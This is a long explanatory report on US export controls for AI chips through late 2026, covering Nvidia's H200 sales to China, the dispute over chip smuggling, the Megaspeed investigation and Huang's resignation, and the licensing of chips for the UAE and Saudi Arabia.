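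Kessler told Congress on July 14 that "very few" of the chips had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). That month Chinese officials told companies they could buy limited quantities for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in all, but should favor Chinese processors for inference (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, republished from Reuters). This split matches the strengths of Chinese chips, since inference is easier to move to Huawei's hardware than training, which requires thousands of chips to work together reliably for months.

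ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Washington had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

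| H200s for China | Number |
|---|---|
| Licensed by Washington, as reported in December 2026 | 579,868 |
| Total Beijing might allow, as reported in July 2026 | fewer than 200,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Obtained by each of several large internet companies, by early November 2026 | about 10,000 |

The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which comes from two unnamed people, does not fit Nvidia's accounts. H200 sales to China were under 1% of data center revenue in the quarter that ended in July, or less than $1 billion. Adding the $2.4 billion from the next quarter gives at most about $3.4 billion. Even at $25,000 per chip, a low price for an H200, that would pay for only 136,000 chips. Either Nvidia still owned most of the chips in Hong Kong, or the sources were counting licensed chips rather than chips in storage. The second explanation is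 plausible because the number of chips licensed is so close to 600,000.

Beijing's import policy explains the low H200 sales much better than weak demand does. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that the export rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

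### Why the shipments stopped

The sales added modestly to Nvidia's revenue. In August the company had included no data center computing revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter. It then earned $2.4 billion there, about 2% of its data center revenue.

On November 17, Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The government had not withdrawn its approval, but Nvidia was under pressure at home. A smuggling investigation was under way, and new rules on remote access were a day old. Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls on November 17. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, as saying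 that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". Caution in Washington and obstruction in Beijing gave Nvidia reason to stop, and the sales were small enough to give up.

Chinese commentators took the halt as a reason to rely less on American suppliers. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese government trade research institute, as saying of export restrictions that Washington "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses". Chen Jing, another expert quoted in the article, estimated that the H20s and H200s already in China could support companies' current operations for 6 to 12 months, but expected difficulty when they needed larger clusters to train their next flagship models.

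Bessent said on November 22 that he wanted to know who at Nvidia knew about possible compliance failures. The officials who approved the sales now also face questions. Lutnick has agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17 about Nvidia's exports to China, according to *Lutnick to testify publicly on Nvidia chip exports*, a page on the news aggregator Semblen.

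## What did Nvidia and Anthropic dispute about smuggling, and what has come out since?

In late 2026, Congress began asking how many Nvidia chips had reached China without a license. Nvidia and Anthropic had publicly argued about this smuggling a year and a half earlier, when Nvidia dismissed some of Anthropic's examples as "tall tales". Huang has since told senators he believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips into China.

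### Baby bumps and lobsters

On April 30, 2025, Anthropic published a summary of its comments on the AI diffusion rule. The company warned that China had sophisticated smuggling operations, and that some documented cases involved "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of chips". It said smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed graphics processors alongside live lobsters.

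*Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Nvidia's response. A spokesperson said American firms should innovate instead of claiming that "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" cross borders that way, and accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators to win in AI. Anthropic stood by its comments and called smuggling and shell companies a well-documented problem.

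Both anecdotes came from real customs cases. In late 2022, Chinese officers at the border between Macau and Zhuhai stopped a woman whose fake belly held 202 processors and nine smartphones. In 2023, customs officers found 70 graphics cards packed with live lobsters on the route from Hong Kong to the mainland. But the processors were ordinary Intel desktop chips, which the AI chip controls did not cover, and neither case involved AI servers. People usually smuggle consumer electronics into China to avoid import taxes.

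Anthropic therefore described the seizures accurately but was wrong to present them as examples of evading US export controls. Nvidia was wrong to call the stories tall tales, and it answered a claim about small components by talking about large machines. An Nvidia server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, but Nvidia sells some AI chips on cards that fit in a suitcase. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal described a Chinese student who had carried six Nvidia AI chips home from Singapore in his luggage for a fee of about $100 per chip.

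Six chips make no difference to a lab that needs tens of thousands. The important part of Anthropic's warning for policy was about shell companies, which can order whole servers in large quantities.

### Estimates of the trade

The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Washington think tank CNAS. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because they relied heavily on press reports of particular deals and had to judge how many deals reporters had missed.

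If the 140,000 smuggled chips in the median estimate were as powerful as H100s, they had the same total processing performance (TPP) as about 936,000 H20s. Nvidia reportedly sold China about a million H20s legally that year, so smugglers would have supplied almost as much computing power as those sales did. On the lowest estimate, they supplied only about 7% as much. The public evidence does not show which estimate is closer to the truth, so it is unclear whether the controls were leaking badly or working fairly well.

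In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20. If an eight-chip server cost about $500,000 on this market, $1 billion would have bought 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips. A full year at that rate would be 64,000 chips, which is below Grunewald and Fist's median but well above their minimum. Sellers' claims can make estimates too high or too low, because some sellers advertise chips they don't have and the largest dealers have no reason to advertise.

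Nvidia replied that building data centers from smuggled products was "a losing proposition", since it provides service and support only for authorized products. That argument concerns how useful smuggled chips are rather than how many there are, and Chinese repair shops weaken it. Reuters reported the same month that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing banned Nvidia chips, one of them up to 500 a month.

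### The prosecutions

Criminal cases give more detail than the estimates, but only about suspected smugglers whom investigators found. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department in November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration into the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of chips. The table lists four cases as they stood when the Justice Department announced them.

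| Announcement | Products | Value, according to prosecutors | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, August 2025 | H100s and other Nvidia chips | tens of millions of dollars | charges against two people |
| Florida, November 2025 | A100s, H100s and H200s | about $3.9 million in payments from China | charges against four people |
| Texas, December 2025 | H100s and H200s | at least $160 million | guilty pleas by one man and his company, charges against two others |
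| New York, March 2026 | servers with Nvidia chips | $2.5 billion in sales to a middleman, at least $510 million of it sent to China in spring 2025 | charges against three people |

In the New York case, prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other men of selling servers to a company in Southeast Asia that passed them on to China. They did not charge Supermicro. They alleged that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025, around the time that Nvidia and Anthropic were arguing about smuggling. At $500,000 per server, that would be about 8,000 chips, not far below the lowest estimate for all of 2024. If prosecutors prove the allegation, that estimate will be hard to believe.

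The case also shows how a large operation could get past inspections. According to the indictment, the accused set out thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to count, and used a hair dryer to loosen serial number labels so the labels could be moved. In the Texas case, prosecutors said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand before shipping the chips.

The agencies also said in their joint statement that export penalties had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. That figure covers all kinds of export cases, so it is weak evidence of how much chip smuggling the agencies have stopped.

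### How Nvidia's account changed

In May 2025, about two weeks after the exchange with Anthropic, Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He said that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack. In December 2025, Nvidia responded to a report that DeepSeek was using chips smuggled from data centers that were built to satisfy inspectors and then taken apart. It said such smuggling "seems farfetched" but that it pursued every tip.

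A year later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said the diversion happens further down the supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into systems for data centers and cloud providers, and those companies may rent the systems to others. Huang said the final users were hard to identify because "they're not my customers".

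This describes the difficulty fairly, but Nvidia knew about it in 2025 too. By the government's account, investigators asked Nvidia for records on one large customer, Megaspeed, the month Huang spoke in Taipei. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. Huang may not have known about the request when he spoke, and a company can cut off a customer as a precaution. Still, by that summer Nvidia had reason to be more careful than the phrase "no evidence" suggests.

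### Chips that report their location

A dummy server can fool an inspector who only counts machines, so some researchers and lawmakers want each chip to prove where it is. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a report by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, describes one method. Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

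No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. The distance between chip and server is therefore limited:

distance ≤ 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometers of that server. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometers away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot speed it up to make the chip seem closer. Checking location by reply time works poorly near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule out China, and ordinary network delays could make a chip still in Vietnam fail the test.

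Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location verification on exported chips. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published the company's main objection that August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that any control built into a chip is a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments will try to exploit. His main example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government promoted in the 1990s. It gave officials a way to read users' messages, and researchers soon found flaws in it.

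That objection is strong against a kill switch, which lets someone shut a chip down remotely. Anyone who stole the shutdown command could turn off a hospital's or bank's computers. The objection is much weaker against the method Brass and Aarne described. Someone who stole a chip's key could lie about the chip's location but could not use the key to stop the chip or read its data. Some risk remains, because the code that answers the server could contain bugs, and some operators have good reasons to keep their machines off outside networks.

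Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, since foreign buyers might distrust chips that send data to an American company. China's internet regulator had cited American tracking proposals when it summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had since built its own version, optional software that could estimate a chip's location partly from communication delays. At the December 2026 hearing, Huang said Nvidia had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling by verifying chips' identity and location. He cautioned that not every customer or country would accept it. These tools make it difficult for Nvidia to argue that location checks are inherently unsafe, so the disagreement is now mostly about whether they should be mandatory. Smugglers will not opt in to location checks, but Nvidia could require them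 as a condition of sale or support.

### What the government has confirmed about Megaspeed

The central question about Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that bought many Nvidia chips, is whether those chips stayed where it said they were. Reliable location data might have answered it. Huang told House lawmakers in a December 2026 interview that Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed came to "a few billion dollars", according to *Jensen Huang transcript shows ‘a willful blindness’, House chairs say* (Stanciuc, 2026).

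Sales of $3 billion would come to almost 128,000 H100s at the price Anthropic used in 2025, about $23,500 each. That is close to Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for all smuggling in 2024. If most of Megaspeed's chips went to China, that estimate was probably too low. But neither the government nor Nvidia has said publicly how many of the chips, if any, left Megaspeed's data centers.

The evidence for the main events varies in quality:

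| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce Department opens an inquiry into Megaspeed | joint statement |
| May 2025 | Investigators request Nvidia's records of direct and indirect sales | joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | joint statement |
| June 2025 | American and Singaporean officials inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang | joint statement |
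| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel emails the investigators | unnamed Commerce official |
| Later in 2025 | Commerce pauses its work at the Justice Department's request | unnamed sources |
| October 13, 2025 | Senator Cotton asks Commerce to investigate Megaspeed | public letter |
| November 17, 2026 | Agencies confirm that Justice is leading a criminal investigation | joint statement |

Senator Cotton requested an inquiry that had already been open for at least nine months, which shows how little the government had disclosed. His letter, printed in swark.today's *Senator Cotton Requests Investigation into Megaspeed for Skirting U.S. Export Laws* (2025), asked Commerce to examine Megaspeed's "suspicious ownership". His office described the company as a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government.

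Whether the sales were legal could depend on who owned Megaspeed. If its ultimate parent was Chinese, it was subject to the license requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and the sales could have been illegal even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia. If its ultimate parent was Singaporean, investigators would have to show that Megaspeed moved chips to China or supplied them for a forbidden use. Renting chips to Chinese customers over a network was mostly legal until the government issued its remote access rule in November 2026.

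The Taiwanese news article *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) notes that Commerce has not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Nvidia's "no sell" list does not bind other suppliers. At the Senate hearing, Huang said Nvidia was still looking into firms linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about from recent press reports, so Nvidia may not have cut off all of Megaspeed's affiliates in June 2025.

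Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It told the Associated Press on November 15 that it had hired outside lawyers to conduct an internal investigation. It also said that Alice Huang had left on August 30, 2025, and held no position there.

### The general counsel's email

On November 9, 2026, Ana Swanson and Devlin Barrett of The New York Times reported that Nvidia had contacted the investigators during the inquiry. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes their account, which relies mostly on unnamed officials. In August 2025, Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, emailed agents at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to reach out about the case. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded his emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case strictly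 according to the rules.

Lawyers for a company that has received a records request normally talk to investigators. It is more unusual for them to cite permission from the investigators' boss, because agents could take that as pressure even if nobody intended it. Some officials thought the email violated procedure and might compromise the investigation. Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request.

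The Commerce Department said it had acted "strictly by the book" and was aggressively enforcing its rules. Its officials denied that Kessler had told the agents to share information with Nvidia or had interfered in the investigation. The Justice Department declined to comment at first.

Eight days after the Times report, the two departments issued their joint statement, partly to correct what they called "inaccurate information", which they did not specify. They said Justice took the lead after the June 2025 inspection and mentioned neither Teter's email nor a pause. The two accounts are compatible, since August is after June, but they suggest different causes. The departments described a case that became serious enough for prosecutors, while some of the unnamed officials thought Nvidia's contact had compromised it.

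The departments' explanation is plausible because BIS cannot bring criminal charges, and prosecutors often ask an agency to hold back while they build a criminal case. The order of events does not show that the email caused the transfer. Teter's emails, Kessler's reply and the Justice Department's request would be much better evidence of why it happened. According to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials told the company about Megaspeed.

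Other officials have raised doubts about how quickly Commerce acted. Singapore's government asked the United States for help in September 2025 and said it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, a log of allegations and official responses. In an interview about blacklisting Megaspeed on November 13, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "Commerce has the pen". Three days later, Trump said of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, "He might have delayed it". Trump did not say how he knew, and the joint statement the next day praised Lutnick's work on the case.

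### Huang's resignation and return

The case became a crisis for Nvidia because of Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. He admitted to the relationship but said he never thought she was a spy. Beijing denies that she has links to Chinese intelligence, and the Justice Department had not publicly concluded that she was a spy. Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation on November 8, 2026.

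Huang resigned on November 12, effective immediately, and chief financial officer Colette Kress became interim chief executive, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). On November 22, Trump wrote that he hoped Nvidia would take Huang back, and the board voted unanimously to do so the next day. Nvidia said its directors were satisfied with Huang's candor and that, based on what senior officials had told them, his return posed no national security risk. The investigation by independent directors continues.

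Trump wrote in a post that, according to the attorney general, officials had no evidence that Huang had broken the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). In the same post, he told Nvidia to continue its internal review of export compliance. On December 3, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. These statements help both, but a criminal investigation of one of Nvidia's large customers was still open at the time, and later evidence could change that assessment.

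The suspicion that a Chinese spy worked at Megaspeed is also separate from the suspicion that the company smuggled chips, and either could be true without the other. According to Hendrix's transcript of the Senate hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren made a similar distinction, saying the main questions were how Huang had put security at risk for profit and why the government had let him.

### What Huang told Congress

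House lawmakers questioned Huang under oath for nearly 11 hours on December 1, and two committee chairmen released the 253-page transcript three days later. Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times. Those totals mean little without the questions, since the head of a company as large as Nvidia would not know many details of individual sales.

Huang said he believed he held a US security clearance while he was in contact with Alice Huang, but he could not say which kind or which agency had granted it. He did not recall telling the government about her. People with clearances generally have to report close contacts with foreign nationals, so investigators will want to establish whether he held a clearance. Stanciuc also reports that Huang had left devices containing company data in a room in Shanghai.

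The chairmen, John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, accused Huang of "willful blindness to his role in our national security" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). They chose which excerpts to highlight and used them to press for export control legislation before the end of the year. In one excerpt, by their summary, Huang agrees that the country needs to combat smuggling and have strong licensing rules for advanced chips. Nvidia had spent much of 2025 opposing new rules.

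Huang's defense is that Nvidia did not know. He told House lawmakers he believed the company had complied with all export control laws. In the Senate, he said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China".

That wording leaves a legal question open. Under the export regulations, a company has "knowledge" of a violation if it is aware that one is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness if the company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A sincere belief that Megaspeed was honest would therefore help Nvidia less if its employees had seen strong warning signs and ignored them. The answer depends on what Nvidia's sales and compliance staff knew about Megaspeed's owners, data centers and customers before June 2025, which the public evidence does not yet show.

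By December 1, prosecutors had not announced charges against Megaspeed, Alice Huang, Jensen Huang or Nvidia, and no court filings in the case were public. The Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, has told Nvidia to preserve all records that might be relevant. Senator Pete Ricketts, who told Huang he did not believe a word he said, also wants the committee to subpoena Nvidia's directors.

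## What did OpenAI and the cloud companies seek for allied and Gulf countries?

OpenAI and the large cloud companies focused most of their lobbying on countries that were neither in the diffusion rule's first tier nor under an arms embargo. They wanted to build data centers there, and the Gulf states had the money, land and energy for very large ones. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the US government to stop capping the number of chips these countries could buy. By July 2026, OpenAI and seven other American companies could receive AI chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) without a license.

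### OpenAI's version of the three tiers

OpenAI proposed keeping the diffusion rule's three tiers but moving many countries into less restricted ones. Chris Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs, sent the proposal to the White House science office on March 13 as part of the company's submission for the AI Action Plan. Oracle wanted the government to withdraw the rule and start again.

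He used two terms from business planning. The "total addressable market" was the whole world except China and its few allies. The "serviceable addressable market" consisted of the countries that would prefer to build AI on what he called democratic rails. He wanted the government to get as many of those countries as possible to commit.

| | Diffusion rule | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | the United States and 18 named allies | US allies, and other countries that commit to "democratic AI" and pose a fairly low risk of diversion |
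| Tier 2 | most other countries | only countries with a history of letting controlled chips reach Tier 3 |
| Tier 3 | arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China and other arms-embargoed countries |
| Country caps | in Tier 2 | none |

A country in Tier 1 would get American chips without a cap, but it would have to give up Chinese ones. Lehane wanted Washington to coordinate bans on Huawei chips among these governments. The diffusion rule had not required the 18 allies it listed to ban them. He also suggested security requirements for Tier 1 data centers, such as using no Chinese-made equipment, having no ties to the militaries or intelligence services of Tier 3 countries, and staying under the control of companies headquartered in Tier 1.

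Tier 2 buyers could still get advanced chips if they met the Tier 1 security requirements and accepted extra protections, including mechanisms built into the chips to prevent diversion. Nvidia campaigned against such mechanisms that summer.

OpenAI's position on China was closer to Anthropic's than to Nvidia's. Lehane wanted to keep the existing controls and suggested extending them to chips needed for large-scale inference and reinforcement learning. That description fits the H20, which Nvidia could still sell in China at the time.

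Apart from China, Lehane did not say which group each country belonged to, and the UAE would have been hard to place. OpenAI's principles of democratic AI included preventing governments from using AI "to amass power and control their citizens", but the UAE has hereditary rulers and no political parties. It is also a major trading hub, which makes chip diversion a constant concern. Two months later, OpenAI chose the UAE for its first large data center project abroad.

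### The Senate hearing of May 8, 2025

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before the Senate Commerce Committee alongside Microsoft's Brad Smith, AMD's Lisa Su and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave. The day before, officials had told reporters that they planned to drop the diffusion rule. According to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), Altman welcomed the plan. He accepted that some limits were necessary, but thought the United States should try to lead the spread of AI rather than stop it. He argued that the United States gains influence when people abroad use its products at every level, from chips and data centers to ChatGPT.

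Smith told the senators that the race with China would depend mainly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted, and that the first country to win that adoption would be hard to displace. He repeated Microsoft's complaint that Tier 2 status had made customers doubt they could rely on American supply. Su asked for controls that protected national security without driving foreign buyers to other suppliers.

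All four witnesses ran or represented companies that wanted to sell more abroad, so nobody on the panel defended the caps. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, was also sympathetic. She represents Washington state, where Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters, and she pressed the witnesses to speed up the adoption of American AI worldwide, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*.

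To address diversion, Microsoft wanted advanced chips in Tier 2 countries to go to data centers that the US government had certified as secure, Fortune (2025) reported in March. The company argued that this would close a gray market of small providers in Asia and the Middle East that do not ask who is renting their machines.

### Selling the whole package

The day before the hearing, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries. Fortune (2025) described it as the global expansion of Stargate, OpenAI's data center project with Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI offered to help governments build data centers in their countries and adapt ChatGPT to their languages and public services. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, including its American sites. OpenAI wanted to start with ten countries or regions.

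The administration adopted a similar idea that July. Its AI Action Plan made international AI diplomacy one of three pillars (Wilson Sonsini, *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*, 2025). The same day, Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" AI export packages, which combine chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. The government would help the chosen groups with loans, guarantees and diplomacy, but they would still have to comply with the export controls.

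Selling chips, AI models and cloud services as a package benefits OpenAI and the cloud companies more than Nvidia. If a country buys only chips, it can run a Chinese open-weight model on them, and Nvidia earns the same. If the package includes an American model and cloud service, the companies that supply them keep earning after the chips are installed.

Google and OpenAI were among the most prominent companies to send the White House proposals in March 2025 (GZERO Media, 2025). Google took a middle position. It supported the security goals of export controls and more resources for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but complained that the diffusion rule put a disproportionate burden on American cloud providers. It said less than Microsoft about which limits it would keep.

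Meta said even less about chips. It also argued that American AI should become the world's standard, but mainly to defend its open-weight Llama models, which foreigners could run on whatever hardware they had. Meta did not rent out computing power at the time, so caps on foreign data centers threatened it less. Google and Meta did not lead the campaign but still benefited from it, later receiving the same license-free access to the UAE as OpenAI and Microsoft.

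### Stargate UAE and Microsoft's partnership with G42

Trump visited Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025, two days after BIS announced that it would stop enforcing the diffusion rule. He and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, with a first phase of 1 gigawatt, under a new agreement between the two governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) named G42, an Emirati AI company, as leader of the group that would build the campus. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42.

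The first phase became Stargate UAE. G42 is building it for OpenAI and Oracle, Nvidia is supplying GB300 chips, and Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. It will cost about $30 billion, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. At full size, the campus could use a quarter as much power as the UAE currently does, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

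In exchange for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers. The agreement reportedly let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth of them going to G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. If each chip had a total processing performance (TPP) of 40,000, like a GB200 processor, one year's imports would total 20 billion TPP. G42's yearly share alone would be about five times the diffusion rule's three-year cap on licensed chips for the whole country.

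Microsoft had been working with G42 for longer. It said in 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in the company (Varma, *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*), and Smith joined G42's board. Washington had worried about G42's links to Huawei, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before the investment. The deal was an early example of trading American technology for a break with China.

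Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips into the UAE under licenses from the Biden administration. In September 2025, the Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more, or about 19,000 H100s measured by total processing performance. Microsoft had therefore expanded there under the old licensing system, though slowly, while campaigning against the caps.

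### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Saudi Arabia launched Humain, a national AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, during the same trip. CSET reported that Trump's stop in Riyadh produced a series of deals between Saudi-backed companies and American ones, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google.

Nvidia agreed to supply Humain with 18,000 GB300s at first and several hundred thousand chips over five years. AMD and Humain planned to spend up to $10 billion on 500 megawatts of computing over the same period, and Amazon and Humain announced an investment of more than $5 billion. That November, Humain raised its target to 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026). Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain around the same time.

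Most of these figures were ambitions, and each chip still needed an export license and funding. By September 2026, Humain was preparing to go public and seeking billions of dollars in outside funding while the Saudi government cut spending. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, warned that finding customers could also be difficult.

### The licenses and their conditions

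On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. At 40,000 TPP per chip, each approval came to 1.4 billion TPP, almost 1.8 times the three-year country cap in the diffusion rule. Humain's approval covered less than 6% of what it wanted to buy.

The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not list. G42 says it will manage the chips under a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment, which it built to American guidelines and which the US government approved, according to Inc. Arabia. The Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington think tank that favors Gulf exports, raised the idea of publishing the requirements as part of a clear roadmap. Publication would show other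 countries what they must do to get chips and let outsiders judge whether the requirements are rigorous.

In July 2026 BIS went much further for the UAE. Its new rule, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), created a list of approved recipients that can get AI chips without a license:

| Recipient in the UAE | Permission | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
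| Government agencies, including the armed forces | AI chips and many military and dual-use items | none |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | AI chips | April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | AI chips and many military and dual-use items | none |

The rule sets no limit on the number of chips, but the buyer and all end users must be on the list, and the usual bans on certain uses and users still apply. Other buyers in the UAE still need a license. BIS moved the country into Group A:5, which otherwise consists of close allies, but the law firm Latham & Watkins points out that this change alone does not allow AI chips to be exported there without a license.

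G42 and Core42 have until April 6, 2027 to "become U.S. companies", or they must apply to stay on the list. BIS did not explain in the rule what this would involve. Anthropic is not on the list, but any company can apply, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave reasons well beyond AI for easing export controls on the UAE, citing the country's help in the American military campaign against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the UAE reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Company lobbying probably explains why the list names eight American companies. But Saudi Arabia, where American companies also wanted to build, got no such upgrade, so the UAE's military and financial value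 to Washington must explain much of the difference.

### What was running by late 2026

The Emirati ambassador in Washington said the first chips under the 2025 agreement reached the UAE in May 2026, a year after the two governments announced the deal. In late October, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were not yet operating, but G42 expected them to start that year (EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*).

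TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* reported that systems with AMD's MI355X chips were serving Humain's customers in Saudi Arabia by the end of August. Amazon's Saudi cloud project was due to launch before the end of the year, according to *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026). In October, Humain and Nvidia announced about 27,000 more chips, which would use up to 84 megawatts. The first phase was to begin in the fourth quarter, with large deployments from mid-2027.

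Those figures imply about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the 35,000 chips that G42 could buy under its 2025 license would use about 110 megawatts, a little over half of Stargate UAE's first stage. The full 5-gigawatt campus would need about 1.6 million chips.

### Would China have supplied the Gulf instead?

Lehane wrote that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting for AI projects and would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party if the United States did not move fast. Altman, Smith and Su made similar arguments at the hearing. A country that builds its data centers with Huawei chips may also adopt Chinese cloud services and models, and switching later would be expensive.

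China could not have replaced the American offer in 2025. The head of BIS thought Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If all of them had been Ascend 910Cs, they would have totaled about 2.5 billion TPP, an eighth of the computing power that the UAE could reportedly import in one year under its agreement. To supply even that much, Huawei would have had to export its entire output while Chinese developers were short of chips. Humain's search for outside money suggests that less capital was waiting, at least in Saudi Arabia, than Lehane implied.

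The argument is stronger for small countries and for later years. A government that wants a few thousand chips for AI in its own language and for public services could get them from Huawei without straining Chinese supply. A Chinese supplier that wins such a customer now may be able to sell it many more chips once Chinese factories expand.

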